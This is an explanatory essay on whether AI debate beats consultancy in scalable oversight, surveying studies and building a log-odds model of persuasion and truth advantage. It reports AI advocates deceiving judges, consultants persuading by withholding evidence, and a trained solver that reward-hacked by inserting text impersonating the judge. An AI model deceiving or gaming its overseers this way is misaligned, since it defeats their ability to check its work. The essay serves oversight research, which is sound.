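# Does AI debate beat consultancy because truth wins or because opposing persuasion cancels out?

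## How debate and consultancy are compared

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their work. Debate is one method for doing this, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and can respond to each other, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) reads the arguments and gives a verdict. Researchers usually test debate against consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Judges tend to reach the correct verdict more often in debate, but it is much less clear why.

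*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes transcripts of several sessions about "The Cool War", a science-fiction story about rival spies. Judges who had not read the story had to decide why the Russian agent Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. In the two sessions with human advocates, the judges gave the two answers equal odds at the start.

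In one of those sessions, a lone advocate argued for the wrong answer, relying on a line in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours any disturbance close to the United States. Over eleven speeches, the suspicious judge demanded more quotations, asked what a supporter of the other answer would cite, and had the advocate paste in the opening and ending of the story. The judge still put 60% on the wrong answer and 40% on the right one, remarking that evidence might be hidden. In the other session, which had two advocates, the case for the wrong answer was much the same, in places almost word for word. But an opponent could point out that Pashkov later drops an invoice he stole from the Cubans into a stolen car, and that the Cubans are eventually arrested. After three rounds, the judge put 99% on the right answer.

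This example covers only one question, and the researchers say they cherry-picked the transcripts. Even if the two sessions were representative, they wouldn't show why the second advocate helped. Perhaps that advocate had the better evidence and the judge recognised it. Perhaps any competent opponent would have stopped the judge from moving toward the lone advocate's answer. Or the planted invoice may simply have been a better story than a vague remark about disturbances, and on another question the better story could be false.

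### The conditions

Telling these possibilities apart requires more than two conditions. The relevant conditions differ in what the judge sees and in who decides which side gets an advocate.

| Condition | What the judge gets | Who picks the side |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two opposed cases, with replies to each other | The experimenter |
| Consultancy | One case for one answer | The experimenter, who picks the wrong answer half the time |
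| Open consultancy | One case for one answer | The AI system |
| Averaged consultancy | One case in each of two separate sessions, whose verdicts the experimenter averages | The experimenter, once for each answer |
| Paired monologues | Both one-sided cases together, from advocates who never saw each other's | The experimenter |
| Neutral briefing | The considerations on both sides, in a text that does not try to persuade | Nobody |
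| Unaided judgment | The question and the possible answers | Nobody |

Researchers measure unaided judgment in two ways. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a separate condition in which the judge model answers on its own. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer before and after the arguments to see which judges changed their minds and in which direction.

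*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) introduced averaged consultancy and paired monologues under the names ensembled and double consultancy. They help separate the effects of debate's components. A judge reading paired monologues can compare the two cases, but neither advocate has answered the other, so any further benefit from debate measures the effect of refutation.

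A neutral briefing is hard to get. Michael and colleagues discuss a similar role, that of the magistrate in an inquisitorial court, who gathers and presents the evidence without arguing for a side. An AI system could fill that role only if its developers already knew how to make it seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve. In an experiment, though, a researcher can check the briefing by hand, so it can serve as a point of comparison long before anyone could rely on it for oversight.

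### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

In standard consultancy, the experimenter either assigns the consultant's side at random or runs every question once with each side. The consultant therefore argues for the wrong answer in half of all sessions, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

More generally, let *h* be the share of sessions in which the judge sides with a consultant who is right, and *w* the share in which the judge sides with one who is wrong. Then

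accuracy = ½*h* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *w*).

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between *h* and *w*. If a consultant is equally persuasive whether right or wrong, the judge scores 50%, even if the judge always believes the consultant or never does. To score above 50%, the judge has to believe right consultants more often than wrong ones.

Michael and colleagues had two reasons for random assignment. The first concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful, and consultancy is designed to reproduce the worst case of this. The second reason is to make consultancy comparable to debate. A debate starts with one advocate for each answer, so the setup gives the judge no hint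 about which is right, and random assignment does the same for consultancy. A researcher who had run experiments of this kind explained in an online exchange that if a model is known to be right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising it at all.

That exchange followed an essay by Roger (2024), *Open consultancy*, which criticizes the rule from the other side. Someone who wanted a true answer would not tell an adviser to defend a random one, so outperforming such an adviser is weak evidence that a method works well. Roger would let the AI system choose its side and train it to be as convincing as possible, expecting it to pick the truth wherever the truth is easier to argue. Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate beat assigned consultancy on all of their tasks, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is assigned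 the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) calls the baseline artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

The objection is strong, as the formula shows. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time unaided. If she believes every consultant, she drops to 50%. A method that only returned her to her own opinion would then beat consultancy by 20 points. The even split is a fair way to test how much a judge can learn from an untrustworthy adviser, but beating consultancy under that split does not show that debate taught the judge anything.

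### The 2023 experiment

An experiment on oversight needs questions that the judge cannot answer alone but the experimenter can. Michael and colleagues met both requirements by letting the advocates read a text that the judge could not. They took their questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and kept only those that most readers missed when given 45 seconds but every reader got right with unlimited time. The passages were old science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. General knowledge did not help judges answer the questions, and in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

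In earlier trials on the same question set, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the passage, and debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspected that skimming the passage had helped those judges more than the advocates' snippets had. Hiding the text forced judges to rely on the arguments. It was also meant to mimic a future in which AI systems know far more than the person judging them.

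Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from the New York University debate team, took turns as advocates and judges. An advocate could write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be verified quotations from the story. A consultant, who argued alone, got double both limits to keep the amount of argument per round equal. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and could stop or continue. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities, and the penalty discourages judges from continuing until they have seen the whole story. The team also ran sessions with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the advocate, always with human judges. There were 413 sessions in total.

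With human advocates, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 as the advocate, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a negligible difference.

Splitting the results by the consultant's honesty explains the two consultancy figures. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If the sessions divided evenly, the overall 74% implies that judges believed honest human consultants about 88% of the time. Oddly, judges did better with GPT-4 when it argued for the wrong answer (87% correct) than when it argued for the right one (74%). They learned to ask it to summarize the whole story or argue for the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was lying. When it was telling the truth, these questions could not expose a lie, so judges stayed doubtful.

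These figures also give a rough measure of push, which is how far an advocate moves the judge toward its side whether or not that side is right. On average across the honest and dishonest sessions, judges sided with human consultants about 64% of the time and with GPT-4 about 44% of the time. The human consultants therefore had considerable push, while GPT-4 had none and may even have moved judges away from its side. Debate beat consultancy only with human advocates, which is what we would expect if an opponent helps mainly by cancelling out an advocate's push.

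Michael and colleagues attribute the same pattern to skill, arguing that as advocates improve, consultancy gets worse and debate gets better. The fall in consultancy from 80% to 74% fits both explanations. The rise in debate from 78% to 84% would favour theirs, since cancellation does not explain it, but neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human one. The evidence for the main result is not overwhelming either. The gap between 84% and 74% has a p-value of 0.04 (0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The team also devised the consultancy condition only in June 2023, four months into collecting data, and some of the participants had changed by then.

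Cancellation cannot fully explain this experiment's results, though. The judges started at even odds, so two pushes that exactly offset each other should have left them near 50% accuracy. They reached 84%, so they learned something from the debates. Judges in human consultancies saw more of the story (5.8%, against 3.5% in debates) and had more rounds (4 on average, against 2.7), so the amount of information does not explain debate's advantage. But in 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to present that evidence without being asked.

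But hidden text makes this benefit possible. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of it came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Kenton and colleagues also call the setup artificial, because a future system will surpass its judge in reasoning as well as in what it has read. Later experiments without hidden text have mostly found the same ordering with human judges. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found it for disputed claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues found it for little-known scientific and technological developments.

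### Three explanations

Each explanation is a claim about net advantage, which is what one side has left after two opposing influences offset each other.

- Truth wins. Lies are harder to defend than to refute, as the original proposal assumed, so the correct or better-supported side keeps an advantage after both have spoken (a truth advantage).
- Persuasion cancels. Each advocate pushes about equally hard whatever the merits, so debate leaves the judge roughly where unaided judgment would have, while a lone advocate drags the judge off course.
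- Ease wins. The side that is easier to make appealing keeps an advantage whatever its merits (an ease advantage), and debate looks accurate only where the true answer happens to be the easier one to argue.

More than one of these effects can operate in the same debate, but which is strongest matters a great deal for oversight. If opposing persuasion merely cancels out, debate can protect a judge from a manipulative adviser but cannot teach the judge anything new. The judge would then do no better than they would have unaided, which may mean chance accuracy on questions beyond their competence. An overseer could get the same protection more simply by ignoring the AI systems. If the side that is easier to argue wins, the result is worse, because debate would steadily move judges toward that side while giving them the impression of having heard both. Debate would let a weak judge supervise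 a stronger system on questions the judge could not have answered only if truth has an advantage.

Researchers who have an answer key, an independent record of the right answers, can at least measure how often the verdicts are right. Moral and policy questions have no such key, and Michael and colleagues did not test them. They warn that debate might work differently on political or ethical issues and with judges who already hold strong opinions.

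## The case that opposing persuasion simply cancels

The cancellation argument explains debate's lead over consultancy without assuming that truth wins. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) raise the worry that finding debate better than consultancy is much the same as finding that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They still think the result is worth establishing.

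Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. An advocate moves the judge toward its own side, whether or not that side is right.
2. Two equally skilled advocates move the judge equally far.
3. When they argue for opposite answers, the two movements offset each other.
4. Debate therefore leaves the judge where unaided judgment would have, while consultancy leaves the judge off course in one direction or the other.

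There is good evidence that advocates move judges regardless of the truth. In the coding and logic experiments of Elasky and colleagues, an AI system solved a problem and then defended its solution to a weaker model acting as judge. The defence made the judge more likely to accept the solution, whether it was right or wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI advocates on science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, like those Michael and colleagues had used. They made consultants more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like most. Judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

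It is harder to observe whether opposing persuasive efforts offset each other, though experiments on competing political messages test this with human audiences. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable debaters did no better against the judge, while more capable judges did better. We would expect this if both debaters gain equally in skill and the gains offset each other. But we would see the same result if truth had a fixed advantage that skill didn't change, so it supports the idea that gains in skill offset each other, but not that truth has no advantage. The setup also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, which two colluding copies of a model would not do.

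Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence that debate returns judges to their unaided view. They gave a weak judge model 100 grade-school maths problems and measured how much better an AI system scored with the judge when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. The maximum is 2. Various forms of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, and various forms of debate between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24. By their formula, the unaided score corresponds to an average probability of 81% on the right answer, and the debate scores to about 85%. So the judge could have gained most of debate's lead over consultancy by ignoring the advocates. Cancellation can't explain the other four percentage points, but 100 easy questions are too few to put much weight on them.

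### A model in log odds

The effects of opposing arguments are awkward to add as probabilities, because a judge at 95% cannot move up another 20 points. Log odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. If the judge assigns probability *P* to the right answer, the log odds are ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In *Open consultancy*, Roger calls log odds the natural space for rewarding convincingness.

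Khan and colleagues used an equivalent scale. They rated debaters with Elo, the system that ranks chess players, in which debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The predicted result depends only on the difference between the ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, so it stays the same if both debaters gain 200 points. Measuring persuasiveness this way therefore assumes that opposing skill cancels.

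The whole argument needs three quantities, all in log odds:

- *b* is the judge's starting lean toward the right answer.
- *p* is the push, the distance that an average advocate moves the judge toward its side.
- *t* is the truth advantage. Half of it strengthens the advocate who is right, whose total push is *p* + *t*/2, and half of it weakens the advocate who is wrong, whose total push is *p* − *t*/2.

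A consultant who is right leaves the judge at *b* + *p* + *t*/2. A consultant who is wrong leaves the judge at *b* − *p* + *t*/2. In debate both pushes apply, in opposite directions:

*b* + (*p* + *t*/2) − (*p* − *t*/2) = *b* + *t*.

The push has dropped out. If *t* is zero, what remains is *b*, the judge's unaided lean.

A lean of *x* gives a right verdict with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). The table applies this formula to four cases, all with *p* = 1.5. The values are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

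| *b* | *t* | Unaided | Consultant right | Consultant wrong | Consultancy overall | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 62.2% | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 62.2% | 90.0% | 31.0% | 60.5% | 71.1% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 37.8% | 73.1% | 11.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 62.2% | 87.0% | 25.0% | 56.0% | 57.4% |

In the top row, debate beats consultancy by almost five points, although truth has no advantage and the judge learns nothing. With a truth advantage *t* of 0.4, the gap widens to more than ten points, and debate also beats unaided judgment by about nine. But we can't tell from the size of the gap whether truth has an advantage. If *t* is zero and the push doubles to 3, consultancy falls to 52.3% and debate leads by almost ten points.

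### What pure cancellation predicts

If *t* is zero, judges have the same average lean in both protocols, and only the spread differs. In the top row of the table, the two consultancies leave the judge at +2.0 and −1.0, which average 0.5, and debate leaves the judge at 0.5. Spread lowers accuracy because a judge who already leans the right way gains less from a push toward the right answer than they lose from an equal push away from it. The consultant arguing for the right answer raises the chance of a right verdict by 26 points, while the one arguing for the wrong answer lowers it by 35.

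This suggests a check that doesn't depend on the size of the push. A researcher who records the judges' probabilities, and not just their verdicts, can convert those probabilities to log odds and average them. In the model, the average lean is *t*/2 higher in debate than in consultancy. With *t* = 0.4 the two averages are 0.9 and 0.7, whatever the value of *p*. The average can't be used if any judge reports 0% or 100%, because the log odds are then infinite. This problem didn't arise for Khan and colleagues, whose human judges had to answer between 5% and 95%.

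Pure cancellation also predicts that debate's lead over consultancy grows with the push, *p*. With *b* = 0.5 and *t* = 0, debate leads by 0.7 points when *p* is 0.5, by 4.8 when it is 1.5, and by 9.9 when it is 3. The lead grows only because consultancy gets worse, so experiments with increasingly persuasive AI systems could show debate pulling further ahead even if judges learned nothing from the debates. The decline in consultancy would still matter, because people already use AI systems in a similar way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy.

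However, cancellation alone can't give debate a lead larger than the judge's unaided accuracy minus 50% on any one question, because even a consultant who always persuades the judge only lowers the judge's accuracy to 50%. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues started near even odds, so cancellation could account for little of debate's ten-point lead there.

Consultancy beats debate when unaided judges score below 50%. In the third row of the table, the unaided judge is right 37.8% of the time. Debate leaves that figure unchanged, while consultancy raises it to 42.5%. Consultancy moves accuracy toward 50% from either direction, which helps a judge who would otherwise do worse than chance.

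Popular misconceptions are a ready source of questions that most unaided judges get wrong. An experimenter with an answer key could identify such questions by testing judges without any assistance. Under pure cancellation, consultancy should beat debate on these questions. If debate stays ahead, the side arguing for the truth has a net advantage on them. Under pure cancellation, a set that also includes questions most judges get right could show no overall gap, because debate's gains on those would offset its losses on the others. That could be one reason why debate's lead varies so much between tasks.

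### Khan and Roger on convincingness

In the model, an argument sways the judge by the same amount in debate as in consultancy. Fabien Roger and Akbir Khan, lead author on the 2024 QuALITY experiments, disagreed about this assumption in the comments under Roger's essay.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger gives each side a convincingness score for the best case an AI system can make for it, and describes a situation where letting the system choose its side would beat even debate. Suppose the correct side is slightly more convincing on average, but each score varies widely from question to question in ways the system can't predict. Debate sets one noisy score against another, so the correct side wins little more than half the time. A consultant that can choose its side will always choose the correct one, because that side has the higher expected score.

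Roger lists the assumptions behind this example and calls them somewhat unrealistic. One is that placing the two justifications side by side doesn't change how convincing either is. The log-odds model above needs the same assumption.

Khan argued that convincingness depends on the protocol and the judge, so the same argument has different scores in consultancy and debate. The two sides' scores must sum to one in debate, but not in consultancy. For example, he said he could write one plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge would accept each in separate consultancies but could accept only one in a debate. Khan saw no reason to believe that the correct side is more convincing in consultancy, and expected much of debate's benefit to come from two experts responding to each other.

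Khan is right about the sums, but they don't show that truth wins. Suppose each of the two arguments about the square root of 3 convinces the judge 90% of the time. Consultancy is then right half the time. In a debate the judge has to choose, and if the arguments are equally good, the judge will also be right half the time. Having to choose prevents the judge from believing both sides, but it doesn't determine which side the judge believes. In the top row of the table, the right consultant wins 88.1% of the time and the wrong one 73.1%, a total of 161%. In debate, the right side wins 62.2% of the time and the wrong side 37.8%, a total of 100%. The extra 61 points in consultancy come from the push, and debate removes them even though *t* is zero.

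Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add a qualification. When an AI system argues for the right answer in one debate and the wrong answer in another, its two scores are certain to sum to one only if it faces a copy of itself and both sides speak at the same time, because only then does the judge read the same transcript in both cases. A system that faces a weaker opponent could win both debates, because the opponent's persuasion would not fully cancel its own.

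Khan also argues that if responding to an opponent exposes errors, the truth advantage *t* is larger in debate than in consultancy, so a model with a single *t* for both understates what debate can do. Roger conceded much of this in his reply. He agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very smart AI systems, largely because interactions between arguments often matter, but he considered it an empirical question when they start to matter and on which tasks. He also allowed that the essay may have overstated how far open consultancy dominates assigned consultancy.

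The maths experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues supports Khan's view that push depends on the protocol. When the judge read a single one-sided argument and could not respond, the score was 1.23, about the same as with no argument. When the judge could question the consultant, it fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, although the advocates' instructions also differed somewhat between the two conditions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, however, human judges used questions to catch GPT-4 lying, so the push evidently depends on the judge as well.

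### A score that rewards even-handedness

Some evidence for debate relies on a score that cancellation can raise without raising accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had the judge decide whether an AI system's answer was correct after hearing either its defence alone or both the defence and a critic. They scored the judge with macro-F1 instead of accuracy because the share of correct answers varied between settings and consultancy makes judges agree with the answer more often, so a judge could get high accuracy just by deferring.

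F1 combines two proportions. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of two such scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for the verdict "incorrect".

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised a problem with this in a 2026 forum comment. If half of all answers are correct and the judge guesses at random, evenly split verdicts get a better F1 score than verdicts that mostly agree with the advocate.

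- If the judge accepts half of the answers, precision and recall are 0.5 for both verdicts, and macro-F1 is 0.50.
- If the judge accepts 90%, the verdict "correct" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9, so its F1 is 0.64. The verdict "incorrect" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.17. Macro-F1 is 0.40.

Neither judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and both are right half the time, yet their scores differ by ten points. The comment gave the second judge's score as 0.18, which is close to the F1 for the verdict "incorrect" alone. It therefore overstated the size of the effect but got the direction right.

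Cancellation can raise macro-F1 without raising accuracy. In the log-odds model, a judge with *b* = 0, *t* = 0 and *p* = 1.5 is 50% accurate in both protocols. But this judge sides with the consultant 82% of the time, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44 for consultancy against 0.50 for debate. A team that reported only macro-F1 would mistakenly conclude that debate improved the judge's performance by six points.

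The artefact explains little of what Elasky and colleagues found. They acknowledged the problem in a reply and recalculated. In their coding experiment with two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the judge accepted 79% of answers in debate and 86% in consultancy. Random verdicts at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, but the measured improvement was 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 points.

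The paper's error rates support the same conclusion. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues report that judges endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. Judges who had only become more skeptical would have rejected more right answers too, so these judges received real information from the critic. But the critic was free to agree with the answer and often had no reason to oppose it, so we can't infer from this result what happens when two advocates have to take opposite sides.

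### Do both sides push equally hard?

The weakest premise is that the two debaters push the judge equally hard. An experimenter can make their skill equal by having a model debate a copy of itself, but one copy may still have better material to argue from.

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models and ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, so the two sides were not equally persuasive on these questions. The difference between the two ratings is the truth advantage expressed in Elo points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a *t* of about 0.58, which lets an otherwise undecided judge pick the right answer 64% of the time. The lead was larger for the more persuasive debaters, and the researchers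 found the same advantage with other judge models.

In consultancy, by contrast, optimising the consultants seemed to help those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at deception.

A simpler explanation is that win rates have a ceiling. If the judge is undecided (*b* = 0), the truth advantage is 1, and every consultant's push rises from 1 to 2, the right consultant's win rate goes from 82% to 92% and the wrong consultant's from 62% to 82%. The wrong consultant gains about twice as much, even though the truth advantage hasn't changed. In *Open consultancy*, Roger similarly predicts that the gap between right and wrong consultants will close in win rates but grow in log odds. Falling accuracy in consultancy is therefore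 compatible with a constant or growing truth advantage. Only debate can show whether the truth advantage is growing or shrinking, because the opposing pushes cancel there.

Still, the same advantage may not appear everywhere. The advocates could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues expect that without such a check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right. Their models had also been trained in ways that favour honesty, so some of the advantage may come from their lying badly, and a model trained to deceive might lie better. If the right answers in the question set also happened to be easier to argue for, that would produce the same ratings.

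The judges' mistakes also cast doubt on the idea that opposing persuasion simply cancels. In the consultancies run by Khan and colleagues, human judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a problem also seen in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. The consultant persuaded partly by leaving things out, and an opponent who supplies the missing evidence does more than offset that persuasion. In debates, the most common reason for a mistake was a weak argument from the correct side, usually a poor choice of quotations, so that side had an advantage only to the extent that its advocate found the evidence.

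Advocates being equally persuasive on average wouldn't be enough for their effects to cancel. Suppose *t* is zero but each advocate's push varies independently from question to question, as in Roger's example, with a standard deviation of *s*. The judge's lean then has a variance of 2*s*² in debate and *p*² + *s*² in consultancy. Debate reduces the spread only if *p* is larger than *s*, so adding a second advocate increases the spread when advocates are erratic and not very persuasive.

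If the side arguing for the right answer is more persuasive, debate improves on unaided judgment, and the improvement could grow as AI systems become more capable, as it did in the tournament. But Roger says in *Open consultancy* that both debate and open consultancy fail if AI systems are so persuasive that they can argue for right and wrong answers equally well. In that case, *t* would be zero and the opposing arguments would cancel completely.

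If the wrong side is more persuasive, as in the bottom row of the table (*t* = −0.2), the judge is right less often after a debate (57.4%) than without hearing any arguments (62.2%). Debate still beats consultancy, which leaves the judge right 56.0% of the time.

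## The case that better-founded arguments win

The log-odds model allows for a truth advantage but gives no reason to expect one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) offered a reason when they proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. They based the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but added that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

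"AI safety via debate" argues that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may still recognise it when an opponent points it out. If the judge can't tell whether the objection is sound, the other debater can point out a flaw in it, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the judge can check. In the paper's example, two AI systems advise someone on where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller only has to judge this last point, rather than compare everything about the two places.

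Irving and colleagues prove a version of this claim for an idealised judge, a fast algorithm that makes no mistakes. With a single adviser, such a judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, if the question is how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, one debater states a total for the whole range and a total for each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. After about 40 halvings, the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test, so a lying debater loses however eloquent it is. But human judges make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison with them an analogy.

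Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two AI systems saw the whole digit and argued for different labels by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge model that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the side with the true label won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the liar could change its false label during the game. The experiment compared debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a lone advocate, so some of the gain may have come simply from letting a system that could see the digit choose the pixels. The liar also could not fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate needs evidence of this kind, since two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if the result is never revealed.

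### What greater skill should do to accuracy

If lies are harder to defend than to refute, debate should become more accurate as both debaters improve. A better liar tells subtler lies, but they still contain flaws, and a better opponent finds more of them. In the log-odds model, this means *t* grows with skill. If greater skill raised *t* from 0.4 to 1.2, the accuracy of a judge with a starting lean of 0.5 would rise from 71.1% to 84.6%. Under pure cancellation, accuracy would not change.

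A flat line is compatible with either explanation, but pure cancellation rules out a rising one.

Khan and colleagues looked for that rise in 2024, using GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and other models that are now outdated. In each debate, one side defended the right answer to a question about a science-fiction story hidden from the judge, and the other defended the most plausible wrong answer. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with up to 150 words a turn. A consultant got 300 words a turn so that the judge read the same amount in both protocols. The researchers told the judge to trust only quotations that the software had verified.

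For the main comparison, the advocates wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive (best-of-N selection). That model had no access to the story, and the selection did not use the right answers, so it did not directly favour the truth.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

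Both debate and consultancy raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level, which counts against cancellation. If opposing persuasion only cancelled out, debate would have left people at about 60% and consultancy would have pulled them down toward 50%. In log odds, debate moved the human judges roughly 1.6 toward the right answer and the model judge roughly 1.2.

Khan and colleagues had each of their 20 debaters argue against a copy of itself, on questions they had not used to rate its persuasiveness. Judges reached the right answer more often when the debater had a higher rating, which is also what we would expect if better-founded arguments win. Cancellation can't explain this result, though it can explain why more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

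It is less clear that refutation caused the rise. The model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and neither debater had anything to refute in the first. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds. The models also tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this tendency by choosing plausible wrong answers and revising the instructions, but any remaining tendency to concede would look like a truth advantage in the results.

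### Verified quotations

Someone who favours cancellation can reply that judges were accurate mainly because of the quotations. Khan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the debaters' speeches. When debaters could argue but not give verified quotations, judges became less accurate. When debaters could give quotations but no arguments, judges became more accurate than with both, so the debaters' own prose, on balance, helped the wrong side. Judges' accuracy changed in the same way in consultancy.

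In the tournament, the stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while the weaker ones invented quotations more often. The persuasiveness ratings therefore partly measured skill at finding evidence in a text, which helps the side that the text supports. Opposing persuasion could still cancel out in everything else an advocate does, such as choosing a tone or framing the issue.

Debaters on a moral question have no hidden story to quote from. A debate about whether to allow assisted dying can include verified facts, such as how many patients request it where it is legal. But software can't verify that autonomy outweighs the risk of pressure on vulnerable people by matching the claim to a text. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

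The mechanism that Irving and colleagues describe also fits such questions poorly. It narrows a dispute to one decisive point, which they note is difficult when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. Policy arguments usually do this. Refuting one of six reasons for a carbon tax does not show that the tax is a bad idea. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated, but they say experiments are needed to show that such debates work.

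They expected doubts about morality in particular. They described an informal game in which players found it extremely difficult to lie about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, but wrote that one could accept this result and still be sceptical about complex moral questions. They worried about whether arguments could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They proposed testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers are biased.

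### What happens when debaters train against a judge

Picking the best of 16 arguments puts mild pressure on a judge, but training puts far more on it because the model changes in whatever way earns reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so that its reward rises while its work gets worse.

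The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right and stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, the model being trained also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

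Unlike in standard consultancy, nobody told the solver in the baseline which answer to defend. This made the baseline closer to open consultancy, so the comparison avoids the objection that debate only beats an adviser who has to lie half the time.

In the baseline, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less closely as training went on, although the solver's reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. Under debate, the judge's performance held steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% under debate, 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the team rewarded it for correct solutions, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, while it declined in the baseline. Kenton and colleagues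 consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because without known correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

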